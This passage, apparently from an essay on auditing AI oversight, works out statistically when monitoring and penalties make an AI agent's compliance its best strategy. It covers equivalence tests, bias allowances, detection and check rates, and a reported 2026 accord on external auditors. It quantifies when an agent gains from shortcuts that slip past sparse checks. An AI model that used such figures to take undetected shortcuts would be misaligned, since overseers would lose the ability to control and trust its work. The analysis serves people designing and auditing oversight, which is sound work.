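| **Agent takes the shortcut** | 16 | 51 |
| **Agent complies** | 1 | 0 |

The contrast is 16 − 51 − 1 + 0 = −36. Only the top left cell varies between runs. Its difference is −8 when the check finds the shortcut and 52 when it doesn't, so the standard deviation is 29.4 and the standard error over 327 runs is 1.6. The contrast is therefore about 22 standard errors from zero, and the game has no potential function.

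Subtracting within each run also gives the right standard error. A missed shortcut raises the agent's payoff and lowers the overseer's, so the two payoffs are not independent. Estimating the players' contrasts separately and combining the errors as if they were independent would understate the standard error by about 15%.

Failing this test doesn't refute the company's claim, because deterrence doesn't require a potential function. The test matters when designers rely on one. Overman and Bayati, for example, treat the potential condition as a specification that designers of an oversight interface can meet by setting its costs and penalties. If they meet it, two players who learn independently are guaranteed to approach an approximate equilibrium. A designer who promises this needs evidence that the contrasts are equal, which an ordinary significance test can't provide.

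Suppose the true contrast in another scheme is 6 and its estimate has a standard error of 5. A two-sided 5% test of equality would miss the difference 78% of the time. With fewer runs, the test would miss it more often, so the designer could improve the chance of "passing" by collecting less data.

An *equivalence test* avoids this problem. The auditor chooses a tolerance in advance, say 3, and tries to reject both the hypothesis that the contrast is 3 or more and the hypothesis that it is −3 or less. With each test at 5%, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −3 and 3, so a lack of data counts against the designer. An estimate of 2 with a standard error of 5 gives an interval from −6.2 to 10.2 and fails. The same estimate with a standard error of 0.5 gives an interval from 1.2 to 2.8 and passes, although a test of exact equality would reject the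 hypothesis that the contrast is zero.

The tolerance should depend on how much harm an unequal contrast can do. The difference between the two players' contrasts is a sum of eight payoffs, each with a plus or minus sign. If the difference is 3, changing every payoff by 3/8 in the right direction makes it zero, so the scheme is within 0.375 of an exact potential game. By the containment result for uniform approximation, an equilibrium of that potential game has a regret of at most 2 × 0.375 = 0.75 in the real game. A designer who can accept a regret of at most 0.1 should therefore set the tolerance at 0.4.

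With more than two strategies per player, there are several of these contrasts, and all of them must pass. This requirement causes the same loss of power as in certifying the margin.

### Allowances for bias and untried strategies

So far, the tests apply only to the strategies that the auditor tried in the simulator. Their confidence intervals cover sampling error, but not simulation error or omission error. A certificate for the deployed game requires the margin to stay positive after further deductions:

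estimated margin − sampling allowance − 2β − ω > 0.

As before, β is the largest bias in any simulated payoff and can move the margin by up to 2β. The new term, ω, is the most that the best untried strategy could earn beyond the best tested one. Suppose β = 0.06 and ω = 0.10, and the auditor makes 10,000 runs:

| | Every shortcut found | 60% found |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated margin | 1.00 | 0.20 |
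| Sampling allowance | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Simulator bias (2β) | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Untried strategies (ω) | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| **Remainder** | **0.71** | **−0.07** |

The auditor can certify the claim in the left column but not in the right one. More runs wouldn't help there, because the allowances for bias and untried strategies add up to 0.22, which already exceeds the margin of 0.20. A bias of β = 0.06 is less than 1% of the agent's payoff range of 10, but it uses up more than half of the margin.

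Changing the scheme would be more useful than extending the audit. With 60% detection, each percentage point of checking adds 0.06 to the margin. Raising the check rate from 20% to 25% increases the margin to 0.50 and the remainder to 0.22, while the overseer loses only 0.05 more per action. If reviewers again skipped a quarter of their checks, the margin would be 0.125. The agent would still do best by complying, but the margin would be too small to certify.

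β is the easier of the two allowances to defend, because the auditor can compare simulated payoffs with logs of compliant work and measure the detection rate by planting shortcuts. If the simulator already uses the measured check and detection rates, β should cover only the remaining differences, or the auditor will count the same error twice.

The auditor has no comparable way to measure ω. A search that has levelled off suggests a small value, but the Go experiments showed that a different search may still succeed, so 0.10 is a judgement, not a confidence limit. The auditor should publish the break-even value next to the verdict. In the left column, the claim holds unless some untried strategy earns at least 0.81 more than the best one tested. Readers who know of a promising strategy can then judge whether it might gain that much.

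A refutation needs no allowance for untried strategies, since adding them can't make a profitable deviation unprofitable. If the auditor observed the profit only in the simulator, the gain still has to exceed 2β. For the subtle shortcuts, a gain of 0.20 leaves 0.08 after that deduction, so the refutation would carry over to deployment if the sampling error were below 0.08. If the auditor observed the profit in deployment itself, the 2β deduction is unnecessary.

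### What the auditor needs access to

Each number in the audit depends on something that the company controls:

| Access | What the auditor learns from it |
|---|---|
| The deployed version of the agent, with its prompt, tools and settings | The payoffs of complying and of each deviation |
| The scoring rules and the consequences of a caught shortcut | The gain and the penalty |
| Logs of which actions the overseer selected and actually opened | The real check rate |
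| Permission to plant harmless shortcuts in real work | The real detection rate |
| Permission to change prompts and train other versions of the agent | Deviations that the company did not think of |
| Notice of changes to the agent or the overseer | How long the verdict remains valid |

An auditor with only the agent and a simulator can reach a verdict about the simulated game. The logs and planted shortcuts extend that verdict to deployment with fairly little effort. If reviewers check 20% of the work, they must detect more than 50% of the shortcuts in the work they check for the claim to hold. If they detect 60%, showing that the rate is above 50% takes about 149 planted shortcuts in checked work, or about 745 in total. If they check only 15%, getting 149 into checked work takes about 990 in total, and the detection rate must exceed 67%, so the auditor should measure the check rate first.

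Reviewers must not know which shortcuts are planted or when the exercise is running. Planted shortcuts should also be about as rare as real ones, because people miss more faults when faults are rare. That makes the exercise slow, so an auditor with only a few weeks may have to accept a higher planting rate and a larger β.

### The external auditors of six AI companies

Several leading developers will soon have auditors who could in principle ask for this access. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that under the accord companies should have four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external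 auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives the reports.

The six companies agreed to hire the auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, and committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

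The published remit covers whether controls work and doesn't mention incentives. A control can work as designed without making compliance the agent's best choice. In the audit above, an overseer who opens 15% of actions and finds 60% of the shortcuts in them may satisfy a reasonable standard for monitoring, yet the agent gains 0.10 from each shortcut. An auditor could still read the remit broadly enough to include incentives. A thorough assessment of monitoring will already measure check rates and detection rates, so the auditor would need only the agent's payoffs and a search for deviations to estimate the margin.

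Whether the auditors do this will depend on each contract. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the criticism fits the terms reported so far. Desai also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a wider endorsement. For a claim about incentives, the scope includes the list of deviations, so customers can learn very little from a certificate that omits it.

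Desai mentions one existing certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical retests. That schedule would suit an agent that changes about once a quarter. If a company updates its agent every month, the certificate will apply to an earlier version most of the time, unless the auditor reruns at least the closest deviations after each update.
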